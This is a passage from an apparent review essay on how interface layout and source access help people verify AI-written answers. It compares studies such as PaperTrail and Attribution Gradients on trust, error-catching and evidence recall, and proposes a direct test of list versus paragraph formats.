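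Lack of time was probably one reason. The researchers advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to process a new question, though it answered prepared questions instantly. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Others found the screen cluttered, with room to read only a line or two at a time.

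The similarity score measures how much people changed the drafts, not whether they corrected errors. Fixing one false number would barely affect it, while rewording every sentence would affect it a lot. The study also did not establish how accurate the drafts were, so it cannot show whether the lower trust was justified. But it shows that people can become more sceptical without doing more about it, at least when checking is slow.

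### Attribution Gradients

In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that reveals evidence gradually, so that each click takes little effort. A reader starts with an ordinary answer based on scientific papers. Clicking a cited sentence splits it into claims, and choosing a claim brings up coloured bars that show how many excerpts support or contradict it. The reader can then read the excerpts and open any of them in the original paper, at the right passage and with a short explanation.

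The bars also separate a paper's own findings from statements it takes from other papers. Suppose an answer cites a review for the claim that brainstorming with AI makes people's ideas less diverse. The review may only mention the result and cite the experiment that produced it. The reader can expand that citation to see excerpts from the paper on the experiment without searching for it.

Fifteen students, mostly doctoral or medical, spent ten minutes examining the evidence for one claim with this interface and ten minutes on another claim with a tool for asking questions about the papers. Both tools had the same sources. Afterwards, the students rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with this interface and 2.87 with the other tool. The claims rewritten after using this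 interface were more specific and more faithful to the evidence, but they did not contain significantly more of it.

The students also opened sources often, viewing a median of 20 excerpts in the original paper. One said that with the other tool, they had to think of questions from the opposing side themselves. Showing contradicting excerpts next to supporting ones removes that burden. It may also reduce confirmation bias, but the system looked only at papers connected to the original answer, so if the answer's sources are one-sided, the bars will be too.

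On a memory test about the evidence, the students scored 51.3% with the new interface and 17.3% with the other tool. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured their design, because they chose the test items while using the new interface. The grades for the rewritten claims are better evidence, though they come from only two claims.

The researchers also prepared the excerpts in advance with a process too slow for an ordinary search tool, and they found some papers by hand. The experiment therefore shows how well the interface can work when the evidence is ready. This preparation and the narrower task may partly explain why the results were better than with PaperTrail. Students had ten minutes for one claim and could examine it closely, whereas the NASA participants had twenty minutes to check and edit a whole text.

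### Layout with and without a route to the evidence

Layout helps readers check facts if it leads them to evidence that could show a claim is wrong. In Attribution Gradients, a click leads to a passage and sometimes to the experiment behind it. The highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' method lead only to the user's own question, so they can expose a misread number but not a false statement about the world. Numbered steps without sources don't lead to any evidence, though they look orderly, as if someone had already checked them.

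People finish sooner if they find the evidence quickly, but also if they stop looking for it, so designers comparing these layouts need to measure how many wrong answers people catch as well as how long they take. Students using the graph found more faulty steps and were, if anything, slightly faster, as one would expect if the graph made the reasoning easier to inspect. Students using highlights were faster but missed more errors, so some of the time they saved probably came from checking less.

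None of these five studies tests bullet points alone with sources at hand. Nguyen and colleagues changed only the highlights, and their participants had no outside sources. Zhou and colleagues' plain text was already in steps, so their comparison tests only the other features. Zhu and colleagues came closest to changing layout alone by testing numbered steps, but their raters were models without sources.

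Participants in the PaperTrail study had sources with both interfaces, but PaperTrail also showed omitted claims and a coverage bar, and it involved a long wait. Kambhamettu and colleagues tested their design only as a whole and suggest testing its parts separately in future work.

A direct test would give two groups the same claims, qualifications, sources and status labels, as a paragraph for one group and a list for the other. Some claims would be wrong and some labels mistaken, and the test would record whether people opened the sources. A third group could see the list without labels. If that group caught more of the mislabelled claims, the best format might be one claim per line with its source beside it and no label.
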